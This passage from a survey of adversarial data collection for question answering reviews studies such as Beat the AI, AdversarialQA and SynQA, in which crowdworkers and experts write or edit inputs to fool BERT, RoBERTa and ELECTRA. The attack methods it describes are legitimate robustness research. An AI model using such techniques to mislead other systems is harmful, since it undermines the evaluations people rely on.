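Edits that aren't hostile can also hurt a model's performance. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, whose editors were presumably trying to improve the articles, and pretrained models performed worse.

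The 2020 study named robust training and alternative architectures as remedies but left them to future work. It covers only ten questions, fifteen expert attackers and one model, so the exact percentages could easily change with other passages or people. The catalogue of edits is more useful than the success rate because it shows the range of edits people tried in forty minutes each.

### Writing questions against stronger models

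Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, *Beat the AI*, which made it possible to compare models. They kept the SQuAD passages unchanged and asked crowdworkers to write new questions. The worker typed a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then gave its own answer. If the F1 score between the two answers was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to try again. The researchers set the threshold this low so that a worker could not win just because the model answered "New York City" instead of "New York".

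Bartolo and colleagues ran the study once each against BiDAF, the larger BERT and the larger RoBERTa, all trained on ordinary SQuAD. Each run produced 12,000 questions that the model had failed to answer.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Share of attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Share of checked questions that people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
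| Human F1 on the resulting test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Longest run of words shared with the passage, average | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the gap to a perfect F1 score on ordinary questions shrank by 72%, from 22.5 to 6.4 points, while the rate at which people beat the model fell by only 26%. Better pretraining helped against human attackers, but far less than it helped on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored above the human figure on SQuAD, but crowdworkers still beat it in more than two out of five attempts.

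These rates are not directly comparable with the 36.2% from the passage-editing study, where each attempt was a new version of a passage whose question BERT had already answered correctly. The attempts here were new questions, not limited to ones the model was known to answer correctly. The attackers, time limits and scoring also differed.

Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each set by the skills they require. The passage states the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of questions in ordinary SQuAD and 8% of those written against BiDAF. Workers had seen on-screen advice to avoid words from the paragraph, and the longest run of shared words averaged 3.0 in ordinary SQuAD and 2.0 to 2.2 in the new sets. The new questions asked less often for dates, names and numbers, presumably because models are good at finding an answer of a known type.

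The harder questions usually needed information from more than one place. For example, one passage says Tamara de Lempicka married Tadeusz Lempicki, and the next sentence says she represented the Art Deco style. The question is "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" Another passage lists the cast of the film *Stormy Monday*, and the question is which musician was in it. The reader has to know that Sting is a musician. Questions that required several steps or outside knowledge became more common as the opposing model got stronger.

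Other types of question became rarer. Comparisons, such as which of two people won an election earlier, made up 11% of the questions against BiDAF but only 1% of those against BERT and 3% of those against RoBERTa. People had apparently learned which questions each model could handle and wrote others instead.

Questions written to beat a strong model were also hard for a weak one, but those written to beat a weak model were much easier for a strong one. RoBERTa scored 64.3 F1 on the questions that had beaten BiDAF, whereas BiDAF scored 16.8 on those that had beaten RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues also retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and the new copy answered 18.9% of the BERT test questions exactly right, although the original had by design answered none of them. Some of the questions therefore worked because of an accident of one training run, so a rate measured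 in a live attack describes the copy that was attacked better than it describes BERT in general.

### Telling a fooled model from a bad question

A model can also fail because the question is bad. The passage may contain no answer or two, or the writer may have highlighted the wrong words. Workers in *Beat the AI* had some incentive to submit such questions, since only questions that beat the model counted towards their task.

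Comparing answers automatically also introduces errors. If the worker highlights a ten-word answer and the model returns only the two words that matter, precision is 1 because both words are in the reference, but recall is only 0.2. F1 is then 2 × 0.2/1.2 = 0.33, which is below the threshold, so the worker wins even though the model's answer may be fine. The model can also win with a false answer. If the correct answer is "five million people" and the model returns "three million people", two of the three words match, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

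*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reviewed 100 annotations from Dynabench, a platform for collecting adversarial data, and treated both errors as separate categories. It drew no strong conclusions about how common the errors are because the sample was so small.

Bartolo and colleagues screened out bad questions in several stages. Of 1,386 people who completed the training task, 752 qualified. After every batch, the researchers read a sample of each worker's tasks. The sample size for a worker with n completed tasks was 5 log₁₀(n) + 1, rounded down, so they read 11 tasks from someone who had completed 100. If fewer than 80% of the sampled tasks were acceptable, they discarded everything the worker had written. They did this for 99 workers.

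Finally, at least three other workers answered each validation and test question. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question if at least one of these answers matched the writer's. The check removed 12% to 17% of the questions, and more when the opponent was stronger. It did not cover the 10,000 training questions in each set, so the training sets probably contain more bad questions than the test sets.

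Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 36% of attempts against RoBERTa (0.440 × 0.826) and 52% of attempts against BiDAF produced a question that both beat the model and passed the check. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), which studies questions about images, also distinguishes claimed from validated error rates, and it compares its claimed rate with the 44.0% and 47.1% from *Beat the AI*. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports a validated error rate of 21.4% in a later live attack on a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, so these rates vary a good deal between studies even after validation.

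The check can also reject a good question because it is hard, as Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge. If all three workers overlook the second step of an inference, the question is discarded even though the passage supports the writer's answer. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* used a more informative check, in which annotators could mark a question as unanswerable and choose a reason, such as missing information or more than one correct option. It found that nearly all of its program-generated examples were valid, and it attributed the wrong human answers to ordinary mistakes.

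Human F1 fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. Either harder or vaguer questions would produce this drop. Longer answers may also contribute, because two people are less likely to highlight the same words. Both scores look worse than SQuAD's 91.2 partly because each new question has only one reference answer. Since human scores also fell, failures to read cannot account for all of the drop in model scores on the RoBERTa set.

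The other two studies used simpler checks. Quizbowl players showed that they could answer a sample of the quiz writers' questions. In the passage-editing study, one expert confirmed that the altered passages preserved the meaning and the answer. This is a weaker check than using several independent readers, especially for edits meant to make the text less clear, such as making references ambiguous.

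### Which remedies fit which attacks

Most of the earlier defences address distractors. The table below compares them with what people did in the three studies.

| Attack by people | Closest earlier remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor sentence | Varied distractors in training, second correct answers, sub-part alignment | Large gains against distractors made by programs |
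| Paraphrase or synonym | Training on paraphrases, WordNet relations, shifted word vectors | Few direct tests, none against these edits |
| Meaningless characters | Training on gibberish from a gradient search | Large gain on AddAny |
| Deleted context | Sentence selection | Readers did well on the answer sentence alone |
| Split, merged or reordered sentences | None | – |
| Misspelling, lengthening, ambiguous reference | None | – |
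| Question needing several steps or outside knowledge | None, apart from WordNet relations for simple facts | – |

Distractors account for 19 of the 118 successful uses in the passage-editing study, or 16%. Training on varied distractors should help against many of them. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) found that adding their own distractor strategies to the training data made a multilingual model more resistant to those distractors. The negated sentence about the Ottoman Empire resembles the attack that Tran and Kretchmar's second answers defended against, so their method might work against it too.

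Paraphrases, synonyms, deletions and meaningless characters make up another 40 uses, but these match less closely. Programs can supply paraphrases for training, but the quiz writers' rewordings went well beyond what programs of the time could produce. Participants in the passage-editing study put meaningless characters inside the key sentence, while AddAny doesn't change that sentence. A model that scores well on average when given only the answer sentence may still fail occasionally, and participants found such failures when they deleted the rest of the passage.

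The remaining 59 uses, exactly half, belong to types that none of the earlier remedies targeted, including the most frequent one, splitting the key sentence. Sentence selection could even make a model more vulnerable to splitting, because the two parts may not look like answers to the question on their own. Sub-part alignment is more promising, since it links different mentions of the same thing across sentences and can match pieces of the question in more than one place. That might also help with ambiguous references. But Chen and Durrett did not test it on such edits, and a split can place the parts further apart than their search allows.

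The same weakness affects questions that need several steps. When an answer depends on two sentences, a selector that passes on only one discards half the evidence. WordNet is a dictionary database, so it will often lack facts such as Sting's profession. Reducing a model's reliance on word overlap could make it use other evidence more, but this doesn't supply the missing fact or a way to combine two sentences. The 36,000 questions from *Beat the AI*, known as AdversarialQA, contain many examples of both problems, and researchers began to use them as training data.

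## Training on questions written to fool a model, 2020 to 2021

Training on questions that fooled an earlier model might fix a new model's weaknesses, but it might also make the new model worse at ordinary reading, because a set such as AdversarialQA leaves out everything the earlier model could already answer. Two studies tested for this decline in 2020 and 2021, and their results seem at first to conflict.

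### Training on AdversarialQA

Bartolo and colleagues trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on each of AdversarialQA's three parts, which each have 10,000 training questions written to fool a different model. As a control, they used 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages rather than the full SQuAD training set, which is almost nine times as large. They repeated each run ten times with different random seeds.

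Besides SQuAD and AdversarialQA, they tested the models on questions from two other sources. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. DROP consists of crowd-written questions that often require comparing or counting things in a passage. From both, they kept only questions whose answer is a span of the passage. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part | Natural Questions | DROP |
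|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

The RoBERTa part contains only questions that a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa answered wrongly. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa gave 41.0 F1 on this part, and training on questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF gave 39.9. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Questions collected with an old model can therefore still be useful for training a newer one.

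Some of this improvement would have happened without any new questions, because a copy retrained with a new random seed answers some of the questions the original got wrong. Retrained copies of RoBERTa averaged 26.7 F1 on the RoBERTa part, compared with 5.9 for the original. The fair baseline is therefore 26.7, and training on the adversarial questions added about 14 points to it with far less training data. On the BERT part, retrained copies of BERT scored 29.4, compared with 47.9 after training on questions written against BERT.

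BiDAF did not benefit in this way. After training on the questions written against it, BiDAF scored 11.6 F1 on the BiDAF part, compared with 15.7 after training on the SQuAD control. Its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. Bartolo and colleagues suspect an inherent limit to what BiDAF can learn from such questions. A shortage of data probably contributed, since BiDAF has no pretraining to build on. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa to the full SQuAD set raised BiDAF's score on the RoBERTa part from 16.8 to 25.0, and BERT's from 28.9 to 47.8. The benefit of this training depends on the model, but BiDAF and BERT differ in too many ways to say whether pretraining, size or architecture is responsible.

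Replacing the control data with questions written to fool a model lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD questions by 2.8 to 10.7 points, and the drop was larger when the questions were written against a stronger model. This may be because people had to move further from ordinary questions to beat a stronger model, or because RoBERTa learns poorly from questions designed to defeat models like it. Natural Questions results followed the same trend, from a 4.1-point gain with questions written against BiDAF to a 1.2-point loss with those written against RoBERTa. The gain is somewhat uncertain because the control scores had a standard deviation of 3.1.

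The losses on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added adversarial questions to the full SQuAD set instead of replacing it. RoBERTa scored 86.9 F1 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD and all three parts of AdversarialQA, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. Its score on the RoBERTa part rose from 26.7 to 52.7. BERT scored higher on that part, at 54.2, while RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the BERT part. Each model may therefore have weaknesses that persist after training on questions that exploit them. People scored 73.7 on the RoBERTa part, well above both models.

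### A randomized comparison

The control in *Beat the AI* matches the adversarial sets in size and passages, but its questions come from SQuAD, where different crowdworkers wrote them years earlier with different instructions. Some of the effect might come from these differences rather than from the model in the loop.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by randomly assigning workers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions. All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions per passage for a base pay of $0.75. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The threshold for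 a wrong answer was the same as in *Beat the AI*, but workers could also submit questions that the model answered correctly.

Each group produced about 50,000 questions. To build training sets, Kaushik and colleagues took every passage with at least one question that had fooled BERT. If k of the five questions had done so, they selected three groups of k questions:

- **Successes:** the k questions that fooled BERT.
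- **Random adversarial questions:** k of the five questions written against BERT, drawn at random whether or not they had fooled it.
- **Standard questions:** k of the five questions written without a model, also drawn at random.

Each of the three sets has about 11,300 training questions, with the same number from each passage. Kaushik and colleagues built three more sets of about 14,600 questions in the same way for ELECTRA. Comparing standard questions with random adversarial ones measures the effect of trying to fool a model, while comparing random adversarial questions with successes measures the effect of keeping only the attempts that worked.

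They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and tested them first on AdversarialQA. RoBERTa's EM scores after training on the sets from the BERT group were:

| Training questions | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Random adversarial | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| Successes | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 |

Models trained on the questions that had fooled a model scored 9.1 points higher on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA than models trained on standard questions. This is better evidence than a gain on held-out questions from the training collection, because different people wrote AdversarialQA, about different passages and against different copies of the models.

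In this study, the models that had served as opponents gained much less from training on the questions that had fooled them. BERT trained on questions that had fooled it scored only 1.9 points higher on the RoBERTa part than BERT trained on standard questions, and 5.0 points lower on the BiDAF part. On new questions from the same collection that had also fooled BERT, it scored 34.4 after training on questions that had fooled it and 33.6 after training on standard questions. ELECTRA trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA did no better on AdversarialQA than ELECTRA trained on standard questions.

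Kaushik and colleagues tested the models out of domain on twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on how well reading comprehension models generalize. The datasets include biomedical questions, film plots, trivia and school textbooks, as well as SQuAD, Natural Questions and DROP. BERT trained on standard questions did significantly better than BERT trained on adversarial ones on nine of the twelve, and by more than 10 EM points on six of them. On the biomedical set, BioASQ, BERT scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on questions that had fooled a model.

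Averaging the published EM scores over all twelve datasets shows where the loss comes from:

| Training questions (from the BERT comparison) | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2 | 43.9 | 35.9 |
| Random adversarial | 30.2 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| Successes | 23.4 | 38.0 | 29.5 |

Training on standard questions gave the best average for all three models, but training on randomly chosen adversarial questions was only one to three points behind. Keeping only the adversarial questions that had fooled a model lowered the average by about another five to seven points.

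### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Kaushik and colleagues suggest, based on results like these, that trying to fool the model may matter more than succeeding. On AdversarialQA, RoBERTa did about as well when trained on a random sample of adversarial questions as when trained only on those that had fooled the model. On the out-of-domain sets, all three models did better with the random sample. Discarding the failed attempts therefore wastes useful training data.

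However, the two kinds of training set overlap more than their names suggest. The successes against BERT come from 3,412 passages and average 3.3 out of five questions per passage, so at least about two-thirds of a random draw from the same passages would also be successes. The comparison shows that mixing in a minority of failed attempts helps, but not how well a set made up almost entirely of failed attempts would work.

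A later experiment comes close to testing that. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also assigned workers at random, and collected 2,000 checked questions with a model in the loop and 2,000 without one. The model was an ELECTRA model already trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and program-generated questions. Workers earned a bonus for fooling it, but only 1.86% of their questions did so, which would be about 37 in a set of 2,000.

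| ELECTRA trained on 2,000 questions (F1) | SQuAD | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part | Average on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |

Thirty-seven questions can hardly account for gains of six to ten points. People who try to fool a model apparently write more useful questions even when they fail. Models trained on the adversarial set also scored higher on MRQA, the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found. The smaller training sets, the longer passages and the stronger model that writers tried to fool may each have contributed to this difference. The 2021 team also had three people check every question, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had about 20% of theirs checked.

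The amount of checking matters because a faulty question usually counts as a success. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions have a wrong reference answer, the model "fails" all five, and 27 of the 100 fool it in total. Then 5 of the 27 successes, or 19%, are faulty, almost four times the rate among all questions. Kaushik and colleagues discarded a worker's questions if at least 20% of the checked ones were invalid, so a careful worker's occasional mistakes would have stayed in the data. Nobody has measured how much of the loss from keeping only successes is due to such mistakes.

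The bonus also changed what people asked about. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in the validation sets of 1,130 questions from the BERT comparison:

| First word | Standard | Random adversarial | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

As in *Beat the AI*, people writing questions to fool a model asked less about dates and names, probably because BERT was good at finding them. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model then removed many of the "when" and "who" questions that were left. The resulting set had two-thirds fewer "when" questions than the standard set. A model trained on it has fewer examples of a kind of question that is common elsewhere, which could explain part of its poor out-of-domain performance. Questions about dates also became rarer in the ELECTRA group.

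A few workers looked for easier ways to earn the bonus. Despite instructions not to ask about the structure of the passage, one asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The checks removed most such questions. To keep the mix of question types closer to normal, Kaushik and colleagues propose giving workers an existing question to edit until the model fails, but this would also restrict the workers' freedom to invent new kinds of question.

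### DROP as an exception

On DROP, models often did better after training on adversarial data than on standard data, even in the randomized study. RoBERTa scored 24.4 EM after training on standard questions, 34.1 after training on questions that fooled BERT, and 38.1 after training on random adversarial questions. ELECTRA gained 3.6 points from the random adversarial questions. BERT did not improve, scoring 14.4 compared with 14.6 after training on standard questions.

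The most likely reason is that DROP is also an adversarial dataset. Its question writers could submit only questions that BiDAF answered wrongly. DROP counts as out-of-domain because it comes from a different source than the training data, but its questions were selected in much the same way.

The content of the questions may also affect scores. In samples of 100 questions from the BERT comparison, Kaushik and colleagues found that 7 standard questions, 11 successes and 18 random adversarial questions required numerical reasoning. RoBERTa's DROP scores rise in the same order. But in the ELECTRA comparison, the counts were nearly equal (10, 8 and 9), and random adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's DROP score from 27.5 to 34.1. Numerical questions therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

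*Beat the AI* reports a similar pattern for comparisons, which make up 60% of DROP. The questions written against BiDAF contained the most comparisons, and training on them gave BERT and RoBERTa their highest DROP scores. But training on the questions written against BERT, which contained almost no comparisons, also raised RoBERTa's F1 on DROP from 39.4 to 52.6. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something the adversarial sets have in common. They contain few questions that a model can answer by matching words, and DROP's writers had the same reason to avoid such questions, but neither study tested whether this explains the benefit.

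### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Beat the AI* reports strong generalization to ordinary questions, while the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues found worse performance on most out-of-domain sets. Much of this conflict disappears when similar experiments are compared. When Bartolo and colleagues replaced ordinary data with questions written against BERT, the BERT model lost 7.0 F1 points on SQuAD and 2.5 on Natural Questions. Kaushik and colleagues found larger losses on both datasets. The encouraging results on Natural Questions came mainly from questions written against BiDAF, a weaker model than any used in the randomized study.

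The other encouraging result in *Beat the AI*, that RoBERTa kept its accuracy on SQuAD, came from adding adversarial questions rather than replacing ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues also tried this, by adding each of their sets to the 23,100 questions from Natural Questions on which they had trained the opponents. These are again averages of their EM scores on the twelve MRQA datasets. (Many of the published ELECTRA scores for this experiment are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves ELECTRA out.)

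| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| With successes | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| With random adversarial questions | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| With standard questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |

BERT started from a low score, and any crowd-written questions helped it. For RoBERTa, adding the successes lowered the average by 4.4 points, even though the model had 50% more training questions. Adding data can therefore lower scores even when it doesn't replace existing data. *Beat the AI* may have found no loss on SQuAD because a set of 10,000 adversarial questions made up only about 10% of its training data, compared with 33% in the randomized study. The tests also differed, since SQuAD supplied most of the training data in *Beat the AI*, while the models tested on the MRQA sets had not been trained on most of them.

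*Beat the AI* also has no comparison model trained with the same number of extra ordinary questions. Another 10,000 would probably have changed little, since the training set already had nearly 88,000 SQuAD questions, but the randomized study shows why the comparison is useful. BERT trained on 11,300 of the original search queries scored 8.4 EM on questions that had fooled it. Training on the same number of standard crowd-written questions raised the score to 33.6, and training on successful adversarial questions raised it only to 34.4. Without the standard group, the whole improvement would have looked like a benefit of adversarial data, although standard questions produced nearly as much.

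The training data of the models that crowdworkers tried to fool helps explain this result. BERT had been fine-tuned on search queries, which people usually type before seeing the answer. The crowdworkers wrote their questions with the passage in front of them, a style that was not in BERT's fine-tuning data. On the passages used for the comparison, BERT scored 49.1 F1 on standard questions and 45.2 on random adversarial ones, so the effort to fool it had made the questions only slightly harder. In *Beat the AI*, the models had been trained on SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers had also written with the passage in view. Fooling those models took something harder than an unfamiliar style, which may have made the resulting questions more useful for training.

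The two studies also differed in their passages and tuning. Kaushik and colleagues used the openings of Wikipedia articles, which mostly give an overview and lend themselves to simple factual questions. Bartolo and colleagues used SQuAD paragraphs from anywhere in an article. They also tuned their models on validation questions from Natural Questions and DROP before testing on those sources, which is easier than testing on a completely unfamiliar dataset.

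### New attacks on the retrained models

Both studies had people write questions to fool models and then trained new models on those questions, but neither had people try to fool the new models. All the scores above come from static tests, and the adversarial questions in them were written to fool earlier models.

*Beat the AI* shows that a retrained RoBERTa answers more of the questions that fooled its predecessor. But new attackers could change tactics, so these gains may overstate how well the retrained model would handle new questions. The scores also don't show how often attackers would fool it, because the test includes only questions that fooled an older model, while a live attack also includes failed attempts.

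The randomized study can show how a model in the loop changes the questions people write and what other models learn from them, since random assignment rules out differences between the groups of writers. Like *Beat the AI*, it doesn't test the trained models against live attacks. A model might do worse on biomedical questions and still be harder for a crowdworker to fool, or the reverse.

Measuring resistance to new attacks requires having new people try to fool models with and without the extra training, then comparing how often they succeed. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* made this comparison for question answering. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) repeated the cycle of attack and retraining for twenty rounds on a related task.

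## New human attacks on hardened models, 2019 to 2022

In 2021, a team that included Bartolo had crowdworkers attack four versions of RoBERTa live. The versions differed only in their training questions, so the experiment could test whether hardening a model (training it to resist attacks) makes it harder for new people to fool. Two of the versions were trained on hundreds of thousands of computer-generated questions in the style of AdversarialQA, a method called SynQA. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes the method and the trial.

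### How SynQA generates questions

People write adversarial questions slowly, and RoBERTa soon stops benefiting from more of them. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 human-written ones raised its F1 on AdversarialQA by only 0.5. SynQA uses the existing questions to train a generator, in a process with five steps:

1. Take the passages of the SQuAD training set. A larger version adds other Wikipedia passages, except those that share a run of eight words with the test data.
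2. Choose likely answers in each passage. A RoBERTa network does this after training on answers that people highlighted in SQuAD and AdversarialQA.
3. Write one question for each answer. BART, a pretrained transformer that generates text, does this after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the AdversarialQA training set.
4. Let six question answering models, trained with different random seeds, answer each question. Keep, relabel or discard the question depending on how far they agree.
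5. Train the final model on the generated questions, and then on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

The network in step 2 scores every possible span. If s_i is its vector for token i as a possible start and e_j its vector for token j as a possible end, the probability that the span from i to j would make a good answer is

p_ij = σ(s_i · e_j / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each span has its own probability, so the network can choose both "Santa Clara" and "Santa Clara, California". People often highlight overlapping answers like these, in 90% of the training passages. The researchers compared this method with simply taking all names, dates and similar expressions as answers. With 87,000 generated questions from each, RoBERTa scored 33.5 F1 on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA after training on the first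 set and 24.1 after training on the second.

The generator in step 3 sometimes writes a question that does not fit its answer. In one passage, Derek Jacobi plays the Master, a *Doctor Who* character, before John Simm takes over the role. For the answer "Derek Jacobi", a generator trained only on questions written against BiDAF wrote "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" Adding ordinary SQuAD questions to the generator's training data helped. Of 30 questions from the final generator, 28 were valid.

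Step 4 handles the remaining mismatches. If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If fewer do but at least two models agree with each other, their shared answer becomes the new label. If no two agree, the question is dropped. A stricter rule that kept only questions all six models answer as intended would throw out many difficult ones. RoBERTa scored 40.3 F1 on the RoBERTa part after training on questions that passed the stricter rule, and 44.6 with relabelling. Also dropping questions whose answers had a low probability in step 2 raised the score to 45.9. One risk of relabelling is that two models can make the same mistake and pass it on to the final model.

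RoBERTa did better when trained on human-written questions than on generated ones alone. It scored 54.2 on the same part after training on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA, 8.3 points more than with the best generated set. SynQA therefore returns to the human-written questions in its second stage of training.

### The live trial

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each worker one of the four versions without saying which. None of the versions had trained on the passages the workers saw. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 if the model got it wrong and an expert then confirmed that the question was valid. The researchers asked each worker for five questions and allowed at most 50. They did not check every question that the model answered correctly, because a sample of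 50 contained no invalid ones.

The limit of 50 keeps a few busy workers from dominating the result, but a worker with 50 questions would still count ten times as much as one with five in an ordinary average. The main measure is therefore the macro-averaged validated model error rate, which gives every worker the same weight. If worker i wrote m_i questions and e_i of them were validated errors, the rate for n workers is

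(1/n) Σ (e_i / m_i).

If one worker fools the model with 2 of 5 questions and another with 2 of 50, their individual rates are 40% and 4%, so the macro-averaged rate is 22%. The pooled rate, which divides all errors by all questions, is 4/55, or 7.3%.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Workers | Questions | Pooled error rate | Macro-averaged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
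| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| The same plus 314,811 generated questions | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| The same plus another 1.5 million from other Wikipedia passages | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

Adding the generated questions on SQuAD passages cut the macro-averaged rate from 17.6% to 8.8%. This is the most direct evidence so far in question answering that a defence can work against people who are free to invent attacks. The workers were new and saw the hardened model's answers as they wrote, and the comparison model was tested by workers from the same pool under the same rules.

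The paper gives no margins of error for the live rates, but its sample sizes allow a rough estimate. The pooled rate fell from 15.5% to 6.7%, and if all the questions were independent, the 95% interval for that drop would be about 6 to 12 points. But some workers are better attackers than others, so questions by the same worker are somewhat correlated. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 and the average of 23 questions per worker, the variance would be 1 + 22 × 0.1 = 3.2 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 3 to 14 points. The generated questions thus seem to help, though how much is uncertain.

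The other differences are less certain. The rate fell from 21.4% to 15.5% after AdversarialQA was added, but under the same assumption, the interval for that drop would include zero. The two SynQA versions are too close to tell apart even if all questions were independent, so the extra 1.5 million questions may have done no harm. Workers also attacked only one trained copy of each version, and copies trained with different random seeds make different mistakes.

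Some published examples also raise doubts about the expert's check. The model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA made a clear error about the length of the Rhine, giving the long-accepted figure of 1,230 kilometres when the passage says the correct one is 1,232. The errors listed for SynQA are more debatable. One question asks which museum "is specific to the Mediterranean cultures", and the expected answer is the Fogg Museum of Art, but the passage says that the Fogg emphasizes British and French art as well as Italian. SynQA made only about 55 errors in 820 questions, so a few unfair questions would inflate its error rate proportionally more than a weaker model's. The true benefit could therefore be somewhat greater than measured.

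### Static scores and live results

The researchers also gave the four versions several fixed tests, including CheckList, a suite of small test cases for individual skills. Five of the CheckList tests each make a change that should leave the answer the same or alter it predictably. They swap two letters in the question, use a contraction such as "what's", add a random sentence to the passage, replace a person's name throughout, or replace a place name throughout. The third column below gives the average failure rate on these five tests.

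| RoBERTa's training questions | F1 on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA | Failures on the five stability tests | Live error rate, macro-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 11.0% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 11.4% | 17.6% |
| With generated questions | 58.0 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| With further external questions | 57.8 | 6.5% | 12.3% |

AdversarialQA doubled the F1 score but reduced the live error rate by only 3.1 points, while the generated questions added 4.9 F1 points and reduced the live error rate by 8.8. The last two versions have nearly the same F1 score, but their live error rates differ by 3.5 points, perhaps by chance. The static test correctly ranked the SQuAD-only model last, but the size of a static gain was little help in predicting the size of the live one. The researchers conclude that static adversarial tests are a good proxy for live resistance and may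 understate improvements in it. The results for the generated questions fit that conclusion, but the static test seems to have overstated the improvement from AdversarialQA.

One reason is that every question in the RoBERTa part had fooled a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa, which leaves the SQuAD-only model a lot of room to improve. Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University, argues more broadly in a keynote abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) that questions collected to fool a model can misrepresent the task and lower the rankings of systems similar to the one attacked. He therefore considers them unsuitable as a fixed benchmark, but accepts live attacks as a way to compare two models directly.

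The five stability tests match the live results more closely. AdversarialQA brought no improvement on them, while the generated questions halved the failure rate. Perhaps crowdworkers earning 20 cents a question mostly tried small variations on ordinary questions, where stability helps more than multi-step reasoning. The match could easily be a coincidence, since there were only four models and these five tests were picked from a larger suite after the fact. The idea would be easy to test on other models.

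### Comparing error rates across studies

How often people fool a model depends on the rules of the task as well as on the model. In *Beat the AI*, people fooled a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa in 44.0% of attempts, or roughly 36% after allowing for invalid questions. In the 2021 trial, which used the same kind of model trained on the same data, the rate was 20.7%. Workers in the earlier study could not submit their work until they had beaten the model a certain number of times, so they had to persist and learn. In the later study, they could submit any question and earn the base pay. Its designers considered this better suited to evaluation, but it also gives workers less reason to keep trying.

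SynQA's 8.8% is 57% lower than the SQuAD-only model's rate in the same trial and 50% lower than that of the model also trained on AdversarialQA. These reductions are much smaller than the fivefold improvement suggested by comparing 8.8% with the 44.0% from *Beat the AI*.

*Models in the Loop* reports a still lower rate, 1.86%, for the large ELECTRA with SynQA training. Bartolo and colleagues say the rate fell from 8.8% because ELECTRA is more robust and the questions were checked more tightly. The 8.8% is a macro-average, and SynQA's pooled rate of 6.7% is probably the better comparison. The passages also came from a different collection, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to ELECTRA.

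### Writers with a question generator

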